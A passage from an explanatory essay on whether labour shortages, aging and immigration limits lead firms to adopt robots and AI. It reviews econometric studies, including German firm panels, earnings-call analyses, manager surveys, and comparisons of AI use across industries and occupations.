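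These are counts of patents, and a patented harvester may never work well enough to sell. Farm owners do not seem to have gained from the change either. Among the states that had used braceros, land and buildings lost more value in the counties most exposed to the program's end. Owners there would probably have been better off keeping the workers, which fits growers' long campaign for visas.

The Mississippi flood of 1927 produced a similar result. Many Black farmworkers left the flooded counties for good. Richard Hornbeck and Suresh Naidu reported in 2014 that landowners there later modernized their farms and used more capital than landowners in similar nearby counties that had stayed dry. The flood is weaker evidence than the end of the Bracero program because it also destroyed property, and owners who had to rebuild may have modernized anyway.

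Factories seem to respond as farms do. Acemoglu and Restrepo cite a 2011 study by Ethan Lewis, who compared American metropolitan areas in the 1980s. He found that plants making equipment and metal products adopted more automation where fewer low-skilled immigrants arrived.

### Aging and industrial robots

Aging reduces the supply of workers more slowly than a closed border does, but it affects whole countries and is easy to predict. In 2014 the United States had 8.4 industrial robots per thousand industrial workers. The rate was higher in three countries whose populations were aging faster, at 13.8 in Japan, 17.1 in Germany and 19.7 in South Korea.

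Acemoglu and Restrepo studied the growth in robots across countries between 1993 and 2014. They measured aging as the rise in the ratio of workers over 55 to those aged 21 to 55. A ten-point rise went with 1.6 more robots per thousand workers, compared with an average increase of three over the period. Aging alone accounted for about 35% of the differences between countries in robot adoption.

Robots could affect how fast a country's population ages, for example if countries with many robots attracted fewer young migrants. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore used past birth rates as an instrumental variable, because robots adopted decades later would not have influenced them. This produced very similar estimates. Current and future aging also predicted robot adoption, but past aging did not, so firms seem to prepare for a scarcity of workers they can foresee.

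The proposed explanation is that younger and middle-aged people do most of the manual work in factories, so as they become scarce relative to older workers, production labor becomes more expensive and robots become worth buying. Aging increased robot adoption more in industries that relied more on these younger and middle-aged workers, and in those where robots could do more of the work.

Acemoglu and Restrepo found no such effect of aging on the adoption of computers. If aging mainly makes manual workers scarce, it gives firms little extra reason to buy software for office work, which includes much of today's AI. Firms' past adoption of robots is therefore an uncertain guide to how they will adopt AI.

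### AI adoption in 144 countries

*Aging Economies and AI Adoption* (Nguyen 2026), an International Monetary Fund working paper, provides more direct evidence. It uses World Bank surveys of 89,380 firms in 144 countries between 2022 and 2025, which asked firms to describe any new production process in their own words. Nguyen used Anthropic's AI model Claude to sort the answers, then classified 50 of them by hand as a check. Claude's classifications matched Nguyen's for 90% of those 50.

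By this measure, 1,656 firms, or 1.9%, had adopted AI, automation or robots. One German manufacturer now used robots to make metal sheets that people had welded by hand. Only 221 of the firms mentioned AI explicitly. One was a Romanian company whose software checks whether components are mounted correctly, a job an operator used to do. The true number of firms using AI was probably much higher, because a firm whose staff write emails with a chatbot may not think of that as a new production process.

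Nguyen compared adoption with the *old-age dependency ratio*, the number of people aged 65 or over for every 100 aged 15 to 64. A ten-point rise in the ratio was associated with about 0.6 percentage points more adoption, almost a third of the average rate, after allowing for national income, internet use, region, survey year, and the firm's size and sector. The difference by firm size was larger. Firms with at least 100 workers were 1.9 points more likely to adopt than those with fewer than 20.

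The link between aging and adoption was concentrated in manufacturing, where a ten-point rise in the ratio went with 1.2 points more adoption. In services the estimate was 0.3 points and could have been chance. Explicit AI use was more common among service firms than among manufacturers. It also tended to be higher in older countries, but with only 221 cases that result was marginally significant. The places where aging has led firms to adopt robots are therefore a poor guide to where firms use AI.

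Rich countries tend to have both old populations and advanced technology, so aging might not be the cause of adoption. Nguyen's instrumental variable is the dependency ratio predicted from each country's population by age in 2000. People who were 40 to 44 that year are 65 to 69 in 2025, whatever has happened to the economy since. Nguyen carried each age group forward with worldwide survival rates so that a country's recent progress in health could not affect the prediction. With this method, a ten-point rise in the ratio raised adoption by 0.9 points (Nguyen writes 0.09, but the coefficient of 0.0009 per point of the ratio gives 0.9).

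The instrument rules out reverse causation, but it does not remove other differences between countries with old and young populations. A country with many 40-year-olds in 2000 may also have had better schools or stronger institutions for decades, and Nguyen acknowledges that this could bias the result.

The dependency ratio probably also reflects other differences between countries. A ten-point rise in the ratio went with 41% higher pay per worker and 44% higher output per worker, even among countries with similar incomes. Aging alone seems unlikely to raise output per worker that much when it changes adoption by less than one point.

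The main result disappears when Nguyen applies the survey weights, which make each sample representative of its country's firms and so give small firms more influence. Nguyen sees this as a sign that large firms drive the effect. In advanced economies, the estimate was about as large as elsewhere but too imprecise to distinguish from zero, partly because there were only 27 such countries and most had similarly old populations. Growth in the working-age population, a more direct measure of labor supply, did not predict adoption.

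Firms in countries with older populations also complain more about finding skilled workers. A ten-point rise in the dependency ratio went with a 3.4-percentage-point rise in the share of firms that named a poorly educated workforce as their biggest obstacle (Nguyen's text gives 0.34, but the estimate of 0.0034 for each point of the ratio implies 3.4). This doesn't show whether the firms that complain are also the ones that adopt AI.

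Even if Nguyen's estimate is right, populations age too slowly for aging to help much in predicting when adoption will happen. The United Nations expects the world's dependency ratio to rise by about ten points between 2025 and 2050. On Nguyen's main estimate, that would add 0.6 points to adoption, and changes in AI itself are likely to matter far more over the same period.

### Robots that help staff in Japanese nursing homes

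Japanese nursing homes have an aging clientele and trouble finding staff, and some have bought robots. These include devices that help lift residents and sensors that monitor them in bed. None of these robots can do a care worker's whole job, so the break-even rule for replacing a worker does not apply.

Such a machine can still pay for itself by reducing turnover. In the invented example, a device that cut turnover from 90% to 15% and kept every post filled would save $8,000 a year per post. It would save much less at the firm that already kept its staff. A machine that helps workers can therefore be worth more when replacements are hard to find, even though Acemoglu's theory implies that it should be worth less when there are fewer workers to use it.

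Karen Eggleston, Yong Suk Lee and Toshiaki Iizuka examined these homes in *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (2021). Homes that buy robots may be better managed or growing faster than others, so a simple comparison would be misleading. The researchers instead relied on regional differences in Japan's subsidies for care robots, which led some homes to buy robots when similar homes elsewhere did not.

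The robots did not reduce employment. They increased the number of care workers and nurses on flexible contracts, and homes that adopted robots had less difficulty keeping staff. The monthly pay of regular nurses fell, which the researchers think may reflect a lighter workload, though nurses may not have welcomed less work for less pay.

Because the study relies on subsidies, it shows how robots affected staffing more clearly than why homes bought them. Scarcity probably contributed indirectly, by leading the government to subsidize the robots. Japan's public insurance system sets the fees that nursing homes receive, so a home short of staff cannot simply charge more to cover the cost of a machine. In a sector like this, the date of a subsidy may be a better guide to when machines will arrive than the number of unfilled posts.

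## Do firms that report shortages adopt more AI?

Nguyen found that firms in countries with older populations adopt more automation and complain more about finding skilled workers, but did not establish whether the same firms do both. A German survey that follows the same firms over several years can show this. Carioli, Czarnitzki and Fernández (2026) used it in *Evidence on the Adoption of Artificial Intelligence* to compare firms' hiring trouble in 2017 with their later use of AI.

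The survey is the Mannheim Innovation Panel, which covers manufacturing, mining, utilities and business services. In 2018, firms reported how many posts in 2017 they had left unfilled, filled late, or filled with someone who lacked the required skills. Carioli and colleagues counted all three as shortages. About 37% of their 2,973 firms had at least one such post. The survey question does not cover pay, so a firm that offered too little counts the same as one facing a real scarcity of workers.

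The survey asked about AI in 2019. Excluding firms that had adopted it before 2017, Carioli and colleagues found that 4.2% of firms with a shortage used AI, compared with 2.1% of the others. Those percentages come from only 86 AI users, about 46 with a shortage and 40 without. Firms that reported a shortage were twice as likely to use AI, but more than 95% of them did not use it, and nearly half of the AI users had reported no shortage.

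Part of the gap is due to firm size. The typical firm with a shortage had about 39 employees, and the typical firm without one had about 19. Larger firms adopt more AI, and they also advertise more jobs, so they are more likely to have one they can't fill. Carioli and colleagues controlled for size, age, industry, research spending, the share of graduates on the staff and recent purchases of new production technology. With these held constant, AI adoption was 1.2 percentage points higher among firms with any shortage, but this difference narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

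The link between shortages and AI adoption is clearer when shortages are measured by the number of posts firms failed to fill as planned. A firm of average size with no shortage had a 2.4% chance of adopting AI. Five such posts added about 2.2 percentage points, nearly doubling that chance, while five more employees added only 0.2 points. If AI adoption simply followed growth, we would expect successful hiring to matter more.

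They also followed 2,183 of the firms through the surveys of 2021, 2023 and 2025, which cover AI use up to 2024. Firms with any shortage in 2017 were 4.2 percentage points more likely to report AI use in at least one of these surveys. The gap was almost the same among firms that were not using AI in 2019. A single report of hiring trouble therefore somewhat predicted AI use up to seven years later.

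However, reported shortages may have become a weaker signal of AI adoption as AI spread. Carioli and colleagues do not report what share of their firms had adopted AI by then, but official figures they cite show that adoption across the EU rose from 7% of firms in 2021 to 13% in 2024. If at least 13% of the firms in their sample used AI, the 4.2-point gap is at most a third of the overall adoption rate. In 2019, the 1.2-point gap was more than half of the adoption rate among firms without a shortage.

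### Only some shortages go with AI

The link is concentrated in firms that were looking for graduates. Carioli and colleagues split the firms by whether any of their vacancies required a degree. They estimate that five posts not filled as planned would raise an average firm's chance of using AI from 2.4% to about 7% if it had graduate vacancies. Without graduate vacancies, the chance would fall to about 1.5%, but the estimate is too uncertain to distinguish that drop from no change. The pattern is much the same for vacancies in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM).

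These estimates are rough, and the total effect for firms with graduate vacancies is statistically significant only at the 10% level. The data also show whether a firm was seeking graduates, but not whether the graduate vacancies were the ones it struggled to fill. A firm that easily hired an engineer but could not find a driver would count as having both a shortage and a graduate vacancy.

Even so, the split means that a reported shortage does not by itself indicate AI adoption. KOFA found that about six in ten German vacancies without a matching candidate required vocational training. For firms short only of vocationally trained workers, the survey provides no evidence that the shortage led them to adopt AI.

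Carioli and colleagues suggest that firms use AI to do some of the analytical work of the graduates they cannot find, or to help less qualified staff do it. That may be true of some firms, but 54% of the firms using AI had put it into the products or services they sold. A manufacturer that adds image recognition to its machines, for example, has adopted AI without filling any of its own vacancies.

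### Did the AI project cause the shortage?

Suppose a firm decides in 2017 to build an AI system, struggles to hire data scientists and launches the system a year late. The German data would show a shortage in 2017 and AI use in 2019, as if the shortage had led the firm to adopt AI, when the decision to adopt AI caused the shortage. Economists call this *reverse causation*. Leaving out firms that used AI before 2017 doesn't solve the problem, because firms hire developers before they have a system to use. Carioli and colleagues count computer science among the STEM skills, so their strongest result is the one most open to this explanation.

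A firm's existing expansion or digitization might also explain both its staff shortage and its adoption of AI. Groiss and Sondermann's *Help wanted*, a European Central Bank study of firms in 28 EU countries, lists innovative and fast-growing firms among those facing shortages. The German figures are mixed. Of the firms with a shortage, 62% had recently introduced new or improved production technology, compared with 52% of the others, but they spent a slightly smaller share of their revenue on research and employed proportionally fewer graduates.

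The bias could also be in the other direction. If AI had already relieved some firms' shortages, the link between shortages and AI adoption would look weaker than it is.

Carioli and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of labor scarcity with two instrumental variables. The first is the number of people working for bankrupt firms in the same district in 2017. These people look for new jobs, which should make it easier for other local employers to hire without directly affecting their use of AI. The second is the average number of vacancies among firms in the same district and narrow industry, which measures competition for similar workers.

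With these instruments, the estimated effect of having any shortage rises from 1.2 to 6.2 percentage points. Only 2.1% of firms without a shortage used AI, so the larger estimate implies that a shortage roughly quadruples adoption. Errors in measuring shortages could explain part of the increase, because they make ordinary estimates too small. But an estimate this large could also mean that the instruments reflect something besides scarcity.

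The vacancy measure is more likely to be the problem. Bankruptcies hardly affect the result, since even a tenfold increase in the number of people working for bankrupt firms reduced the shortage measure by only about 5%. Nearly all of the effect comes from local vacancies in the same industry, and a cluster of software firms expanding into AI will have many of those. The vacancy figures also come from the same survey, which covers a few thousand firms across some 400 districts and hundreds of narrow industries. Each group therefore contains very few firms, so some averages may reflect little more than the firm's own vacancies.

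Neither the results for graduate and STEM vacancies nor the follow-up to 2025 uses the instruments. The survey is therefore good evidence that AI adoption tends to follow certain shortages, but weaker evidence that the shortages cause it.

Whether the shortage or the AI adoption comes first may not matter much to a forecaster, because a firm that cannot find engineers for its AI project is still likely to adopt AI. But it matters a great deal for the argument over visas. Admitting more engineers should slow adoption if firms adopt AI because they lack engineers, but speed it up if they lack engineers because they are building AI.

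### Executives who complain, and what their firms do next

Unlike survey answers, which are confidential, most shortage claims are public. Harford, He and Qiu (2026), in *Firm-Level Labor Shortage Exposure*, studied what American executives said in 119,004 earnings calls from 4,261 firms between 2005 and 2021. They trained a language model to recognize sentences about labor shortages, including less obvious ones that mention "an intense hiring environment" or "wage pressure". Its classifications were 95% accurate. A firm's score for the year is the share of sentences in its calls that the model classified as being about labor shortages.

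Staff costs per employee later grew faster at firms with higher scores. These firms also spent more on equipment and research the following year, and employed fewer people per million dollars of assets. They increased their investment in AI-related staff and produced more AI-related patents.

Some of this could again reflect firms that are innovative anyway, though patents offer a partial check. Firms that talked more about shortages produced more patents on production processes over the next three years, but the link with other patents was weak. A generally inventive firm should produce more of both, while a firm trying to save labor would concentrate on how it makes things.

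Executives' talk of shortages also increased, as expected, after the United States tightened immigration policy in 2017 and after the government raised unemployment benefits in 2020. An earlier version of the study, *Firm-Level Labor-Shortage Exposure* (Harford, He and Qiu, 2023), found that the 2017 increase was larger at labor-intensive firms than at capital-intensive ones, which is the pattern we would expect if executives were describing a real problem.

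Executives might still exaggerate shortages, but the results held when Harford and colleagues used only the question-and-answer part of the calls, which is harder to script than the opening presentation. Executives also have a reason not to exaggerate, since the shares of firms that discussed shortages tended to do worse around the call and over the following year. A trade association asking for visas doesn't face that risk. However, an executive may still blame the labor market for poor results.

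Much of the measure's predictive power may also come from remarks about labor costs. Kalyani and Ozkan found that remarks about shortages added little after accounting for remarks about labor costs, and Harford and colleagues count "wage pressure" as shortage talk. An executive's remark that wages are rising may therefore be a better sign of future investment than a remark only that nobody applies.

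How a firm responds to a shortage depends on its finances and its power over wages. Firms with little access to finance raised wages more and invested less in labor-saving technology. Firms with more power over wages raised them less and invested more, like the monopsonist in the first section, which bought machines to avoid raising everyone's pay. Firms that repeatedly reported shortages increased their research and process patents more than others. A reported shortage is therefore a better sign of automation when a firm has money to invest and has had trouble hiring for years than when it is short of money and has had trouble for only a quarter.

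These findings don't show that AI took over the work that firms couldn't find people to do. New AI staff and patents show that a firm is developing AI, perhaps for its customers, and the firm may report a shortage because it is competing for AI engineers. The data also end in 2021, before ChatGPT made AI easy to use without hiring specialists.

*Does Worker Scarcity Spur Investment, Automation and Productivity?* (Dueholm, Kalyani and Ozkan, 2024), a paper by St. Louis Fed economists, concluded that higher wages and hiring difficulties had prompted some firms to invest in automation, which includes more than AI. According to a summary by ITIF, a technology policy think tank, the paper found that firms that mentioned labor shortages in earnings calls from 2002 to 2024 were also more likely to mention automation and to increase investment.

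The link between reported shortages and investment is more useful than the link between reported shortages and talk of automation, because investment appears in a firm's accounts. The second link compares two things said by the same executives, and it would also appear if they were using shortages as an excuse for robots they had bought to cut costs.

Kalyani and Ozkan later found that when a firm's labor cost pressure rose by one percentage point, its capital spending over the following year was about 2.6% higher. The increase was 4.2% in industries with a lot of routine manual work and around 2% in others. Research spending rose by about 1% in the industries with the most routine manual work, with no detectable increase in those with the least. This looks more like the spread of robots and other machinery than of AI that works with language. Like the finding that aging countries bought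 robots but not more computers, it is weak evidence about office work.

The result also depends on which remarks researchers count. *Firm Level Labor Related Exposure*, a 2026 conference paper, uses a broader measure of talk about labor and finds that firms with higher scores spend more on research but less on capital. A firm with a high score may be discussing a strike or layoffs, which give it no reason to expand.

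Companies' talk about AI has not consistently matched their spending. *AI Hype or Reality?* (Bass, Dueholm and colleagues, 2024) found that American executives were talking far more about AI but that capital and research spending had not risen to match. By 2025, investment was growing much faster at firms that spoke positively about AI, according to research described in the St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026). Much of that growth came from the largest technology companies, which were building AI infrastructure. Their spending reflects demand for computing, so it is weak evidence of whether firms short of workers are turning to AI.

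### Would managers choose AI over a junior employee?

The most recent study, *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, directly examines replacement. Between June and August 2026, Rost and Stephany (2026) surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms in manufacturing and the information economy, which includes software, media and professional services. They asked each manager to imagine a lasting need for extra capacity in work that entry-level employees usually do. A randomly chosen half read about standardized tasks, such as maintaining data or answering routine inquiries. The other half read about tasks that required judgment and knowledge of context, such as preparing individual recommendations.

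The managers then rated how likely they were to use AI instead of hiring someone, from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). The average rating for standardized tasks was 3.2. Making the tasks complex lowered the rating by 0.54 points, after allowing for differences between the firms.

Rost and Stephany also asked the firms how hard they generally found it to hire entry-level workers, again on a five-point scale. Each extra point of difficulty was associated with a rating 0.07 points higher for hiring people with vocational training and 0.05 points lower for hiring graduates. Neither result was significant at the 5% level.

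These small numbers are not directly comparable with the 0.54 for complexity, which compares two whole scenarios, while the hiring figures are for one step on a four-step scale. Going from no difficulty to major difficulty would raise the rating by about 0.26 points for vocational workers and lower it by about 0.21 for graduates. The estimates are also very uncertain. For vocational workers, the data are compatible with anything from no effect to one as large as that of complexity. Rost and Stephany therefore could not detect an influence of hiring trouble in a fairly large sample, but their results do not rule one out.

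Their method may hide some of that influence. They compared firms that already used the same number of kinds of AI, and each additional kind was associated with a rating 0.26 points higher. If past shortages led some firms to adopt AI, and using it made their managers more ready to expand its use, this comparison would remove that effect.

Rost and Stephany also found that hiring trouble did not seem to change which tasks managers thought suitable for AI, a result that is harder to explain away. If a shortage made managers desperate enough to give AI work they would normally keep for people, a task's complexity should have mattered less to managers who found hiring hard. Rost and Stephany found no sign of this.

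Firms in weak business conditions, by contrast, were more likely to expect AI to reduce their hiring. Among firms whose revenue had fallen and that expected it to fall again, 42% thought AI would reduce their entry-level hiring over the next two years, compared with 28.5% of firms with neither sustained growth nor sustained decline. Firms losing revenue are unlikely to report a labor shortage.

All of these survey answers describe intentions. A manager who prefers to hire a person may turn to AI after six months without a suitable applicant, and one who favors AI may find that it does the job badly.

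### More plans for AI, the same job advertisements

German tax advisers' offices are short of staff, and software can do much of their work, two of the conditions that ought to lead to rapid automation. In 2023 there were more than 3.5 vacancies for every unemployed tax clerk. The research institute of the Bundesagentur für Arbeit estimates that technology could perform all of a tax clerk's core tasks.

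Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar surveyed 1,736 tax advisers between November 2024 and April 2025 for *Beliefs about Bots* (2025). Almost all of the advisers rated clerks' work as less automatable than it is in official estimates. The researchers then showed a random selection of them the estimates for clerks, other tax occupations or both. Seeing the estimates raised the share planning to adopt AI by 9.4 percentage points, from 71%.

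It did not change how many people they planned to hire or dismiss. Brüll and colleagues also matched the firms to job advertisements posted from April to August 2025. The share of firms advertising a job rose by 0.15 percentage points, which could easily have been chance (the plausible range was from a fall of 0.19 points to a rise of 0.50). Only 1.3% of firms would otherwise have advertised, so the study could have missed even a relative change of a tenth or more. But there was no sign that employers withdrew vacancies because they had decided on AI.

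This makes sense for an occupation that is short of staff. The government largely fixes German tax advisers' fees, so a more productive office earns more mainly by taking on more clients. Firms that learned about automation expected higher revenue and profits, but almost no additional wage growth. If AI lets each clerk serve more clients, a busy office may want both the software and another clerk.

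Plans to adopt AI had also run well ahead of its use. Only about 16% of respondents in offices with up to three employees used generative AI often or always, compared with 24% in offices with more than 11. Regular use was still uncommon despite a tight labor market and highly automatable work. Plans are still of some use as a guide, since Brüll and colleagues cite research showing that firms' stated intentions to adopt AI tend to be carried out.

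### Why the studies differ

The studies measure different things, and only some of their results are in conflict.

| Study | Sign of a shortage | What counts as AI or automation | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carioli and colleagues | Posts not filled as planned | Any use of AI by the firm | Shortages in 2017, AI use up to 2024 |
| Harford and colleagues | Executives' remarks to investors | AI-related staff and patents | 2005–2021 |
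| Dueholm and colleagues | Executives' remarks to investors | Talk of automation, and investment | 2002–2024 |
| Rost and Stephany | Managers' rating of hiring difficulty | Willingness to use AI instead of a junior hire | 2026 |
| Brüll and colleagues | None for each firm, but the whole profession is short of staff | Plans to adopt AI | 2024–2025 |

One difference is the AI itself. In 2018, a firm that wanted image recognition or machine learning often needed a costly project and specialists to run it. At that price, a few expensive vacancies could determine whether the firm went ahead. By 2026, a firm could subscribe to a capable chatbot for a small fraction of a salary, and the firms that Rost and Stephany surveyed already used an average of two of the six kinds of AI on their list. When AI is this cheap, a shortage should have less effect on whether a firm adopts it, as in the earlier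 break-even example.

The studies also differ on whether AI has to replace anyone to count. A firm short of engineers may buy AI to help the engineers it has while still trying to hire more. Carioli and colleagues would record this as a shortage followed by adoption, but the firm's manager could truthfully tell Rost and Stephany that it would not use AI instead of a new employee. Shortages can therefore be linked to adoption even if no link to replacement is found.

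The findings on graduates are harder to reconcile. In the older German data, firms seeking graduates tended to adopt AI after reporting shortages, while in 2026 managers who struggled to hire graduates were, if anything, slightly less willing to use AI in place of a junior employee. The 2026 question covered only beginners, whereas the firms in the older data may have been looking for experienced specialists to build their AI. If so, their shortages were a sign of AI projects already under way, and a shortage of junior accountants would be no reason to expect a firm to adopt AI.

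All the shortage reports in these studies come from firms describing their own hiring. None of the studies tests whether claims by trade associations or governments predict adoption. Such claims are probably a weaker guide than a firm's own count of the posts it could not fill, because they often cover occupations that do not require a degree and they combine firms with and without vacancies.

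## Has AI landed first in the jobs that employers said they could not fill?

One rough test of public shortage claims is to compare the jobs that employers most often said they could not fill between 2019 and 2023 with the jobs where people use AI in 2026. Generative AI (programs that produce text, code or images on request) could have had little influence on those complaints, because ChatGPT was not released until November 2022.

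Employers have reported shortages in very different kinds of work. Skilled trades such as electricians and welders topped ManpowerGroup's 2018 list of hard-to-fill jobs, which also included drivers, IT staff and accountants. During the pandemic, hospitals, nursing homes, hotels and restaurants also reported shortages. If shortage claims predicted where AI lands first, AI use should now be high in most of these jobs and industries.

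### Adoption and vacancies by industry

The US Census Bureau asks a large sample of employers every two weeks whether they used AI in any business function. In early May 2026, 39.7% of firms in the information sector and 33.9% in finance and insurance had used it, but only about 14% in retail, according to the bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The rate for all firms was 19.8%, and rose to 25.0% by the start of November. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* reports from the same survey that construction, transport and agriculture lag behind.

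European firms show a similar pattern. In Eurostat's survey, AI adoption passed 40% in information and communication and in professional, scientific and technical services, according to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026).

Other measures put AI adoption much higher. Ramp, which processes firms' card payments and bills, counts any customer that paid for an AI product during the month as an adopter. Its figure for September 2026 was 55.9% (Benaich, 2026, *AI adoption in 2026*). Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries and found 69% adoption. The Census figure weights small and large firms equally, and Ramp's customers are unusually keen on technology. The ranking of industries by adoption is more useful here than the adoption levels.

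*Which businesses are using AI technology?* (Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, 2026) gives Ramp's ranking of seven industries by AI use. From most to least, they are information, finance and insurance, manufacturing, retail, health care and social assistance, construction, and hotels and restaurants. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' monthly survey of job openings, hotels and restaurants had the highest vacancy rate of the seven in 2021 and 2022, and health care had the second highest. The other five had rates closer together, and some changed places from month to month.

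Those two positions are enough for a rough rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists are in the same order and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / n(n² − 1)

where n is the number of industries and d is the difference between an industry's two ranks. Hotels and restaurants ranked first for vacancies and seventh for AI, so d is 6 and d² is 36. Health care ranked second and fifth, which adds 9.

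The other five industries share vacancy ranks three to seven. If they were in the same order as for AI, they would add 17 to the sum of squared rank differences, and ρ would be 1 − (6 × 62)/336, or −0.11. If they were in the reverse order, they would add 65, and ρ would be −0.96. The correlation is therefore negative whatever the order of those five.

The correlation depends on where health care ranks for AI use, though. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, written by a health care consultant, reports that health care's AI use was 25.3% in the latest Census figures, just above the average for all firms. If health care ranked third instead of fifth, ρ would lie between −0.79 and 0.14. Including professional services, which are not among the seven and had both many vacancies and high AI use, would move ρ toward zero. Even so, no plausible ranking gives a strong positive correlation.

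Comparing Census figures across dates is also risky because the survey question has changed. In November 2025 the bureau broadened it from AI used "in producing goods or services" to AI used in any business function. In October 2026 an executive order led the bureau to ask about "Super Intelligence" instead, as Willison (2026) found in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. Health care's reported use dropped from 27.6% to 24.6% in the first survey with the new wording. Some of that drop may be noise, since Goldschlag, an economist at the Economic Innovation Group, puts the standard errors for sectors at about one to three percentage points.

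A hotel may be short of cooks while its marketing staff use a chatbot. A comparison by industry would show a labor shortage and AI adoption in the same industry, even though the AI does none of the cooks' work.

### Ten occupations compared

*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) gives figures on generative AI use in individual occupations. It draws on a survey of nearly 14,000 American workers, conducted in four waves between August 2025 and May 2026. Each worker saw the ten most important tasks for their occupation, picked the ones they performed, and said which of those they regularly used generative AI for. By May 2026, 45% of workers used it for their jobs.

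AI companies also publish data on how people use their models. Anthropic's Economic Index, for example, sorts conversations with Claude by the task they seem to involve. But the sorting software usually has no data on the user's occupation. In a comparable OpenAI dataset, more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations fell under editing written materials, though only 2.4% of workers are in occupations that officially include that task. A lawyer polishing a contract and a nurse rewriting a memo would both look like editors. Surveying workers avoids this problem, but it misses AI that they don't notice and machines such as driverless trucks.

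AI exposure scores can't replace a measure of actual use either. Bick and colleagues compared their results with several widely used scores, which explained between 5% and 53% of the differences in AI use across occupations.

| Occupation | Shortage claimed, 2019–23? | Pay evidence | AI exposure | AI use in 2026 | Sign of displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software developers | Yes, widely | Strong demand in 2021, much weaker by 2025 | High | 78.8% | Disputed; fewer young workers |
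| Customer support staff | Yes, mainly because of turnover | Low pay | High | Chatbots answer many routine questions | Disputed; fewer young workers |
| Translators | Rarely, except for subtitles and interpreting | Low freelance rates | High | Machine translation is routine | Yes, in freelance work |
| Writers | No | Many people compete for the work | High | 80.4% among public relations specialists | Yes, in freelance work |
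| Accountants | Yes, widely | Starting pay trailed finance and technology | High | High in business and finance jobs generally | Little so far |
| Radiologists | Yes | Very high pay, rising about as fast as the average | High for reading scans | Common as an aid | None |
| Nurses | Yes, widely | Rose sharply in the pandemic, especially for agency staff | Low at the bedside | 10.4% among licensed practical nurses | None |
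| Electricians | Yes, widely | Rising | Low | Low, as in most repair and installation work | None; AI has raised demand |
| Construction workers | Yes, widely | Rising | Low | 10.4% among painters | None |
| Farm workers | Yes, widely | Rose faster than other pay until the 2025 cut in the wage floor | Low for chatbots, higher for robots in some crops | Low | Little from AI |

The percentages are from Bick and colleagues. Registered nurses have more training than licensed practical nurses, do more paperwork, and may use AI more.

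Eight of the ten occupations had clear shortage claims. AI has reached four of them (software, customer support, accounting and radiology) and barely reached the other four. It has also reached both occupations without a general shortage claim. The sample is too small and hand-picked for statistics, but in these ten occupations, whether the work is done on a screen would have predicted AI's reach much better than whether employers claimed a shortage.

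### Why AI reached software and accounting

AI is about as easy to adopt in software development as in any other job. The work is already digital, developers can often check AI-written code by running it, and nobody needs a license to write code. Developers are also expensive, so an AI subscription costing a few hundred dollars a year pays for itself if it saves a few hours.

The timing fits a shortage explanation poorly, because firms adopted AI coding tools fastest when programmers were becoming easier to hire. Technology firms complained most about scarce developers in 2021 and early 2022, then began large layoffs late in 2022, just before the tools spread. By 2025, developers in Germany had also lost their status as a shortage occupation.

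AI still does less of the work than it could. *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) reports that Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory found meaningful use of Claude for only 33% of the tasks in computing and mathematical jobs, although AI could in theory help with 94%.

Accounting offers better support for using shortage claims as a guide to where AI will land first. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2022 that more than 300,000 American accountants and auditors had left their jobs in two years, and the number of students taking accounting degrees was falling. Part of the problem was a rule that most new certified accountants needed 150 hours of college credit, which in practice meant a fifth year of study. Pay was also part of the problem. In 2024, a panel set up by the profession's main American body recommended that firms raise starting salaries, which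 had fallen behind those in other business careers.

Bookkeeping suits AI because it is mostly sorting records, and the accounts have to balance. Jung Ho Choi and Chloe Xie found in 2025 that accountants who used generative AI served more clients each week and finished their monthly accounts about a week sooner. But a qualified person must still sign an audit and answer for it, so a firm short of auditors can use AI to prepare audits faster but still needs auditors to sign them. The German tax advisers who planned to adopt AI without cutting their hiring were in much the same position.

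Bick and colleagues found AI use just as high among personal financial advisors (79.7%) and among market research analysts and marketing specialists (78.7%) as among accountants. British marketing associates did not meet the Migration Advisory Committee's test for a shortage. A shortage of accountants may well have made firms keener on AI tools, but workers in office jobs of this kind use AI whether or not recruits are scarce.

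### Translation and writing

Some of the clearest signs of displacement come from work where few employers had reported a shortage. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) cites research showing that, on freelance platforms, demand for skills AI can replace, such as writing and translation, fell by 20% to 50%. Demand for skills that complement AI, such as building chatbots, held steady or grew.

Stevens tracked how much Ramp's customers spent on freelance platforms such as Upwork and Fiverr. The platforms' share of the firms' total spending fell from 0.66% in late 2021 to 0.14% in the third quarter of 2025, while the share paid to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85%. More than half of the firms that used the platforms in the spring of 2022 spent nothing on them three years later.

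To separate AI from other causes, Stevens compared firms that had relied heavily on freelancers with firms that had relied on them less. The heaviest users cut their freelance spending more and increased their AI spending more, adding about three cents for each dollar they cut. The next-heaviest users added 30 cents per dollar, so the saving is very uncertain. The heaviest users' spending on freelancers had also been unusually high in late 2021, so some of the fall may have been a return to normal. The comparison also leaves out the time a firm's own staff spend prompting an AI model and correcting its work.

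Freelancers are easy to replace with AI for reasons that have little to do with scarcity. They deliver their work as files, most of it needs no license, and a client can stop ordering without dismissing anyone. Clients will often accept an imperfect product description or a rough translation at a hundredth of the price. They don't claim shortages because platforms offer them applicants from all over the world within hours, so they have no vacant posts to report and don't need to request visas.

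In 2021, companies that subtitle films for streaming services did say they could not find enough translators. Subtitlers' associations gave the familiar reply that experienced people were leaving because the rates were too low. Those low rates did not protect the remaining work from AI. The break-even rule implies that cheap labor should delay automation, but software that costs almost nothing per page can undercut even a badly paid translator.

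### Building sites, hospital wards and farms

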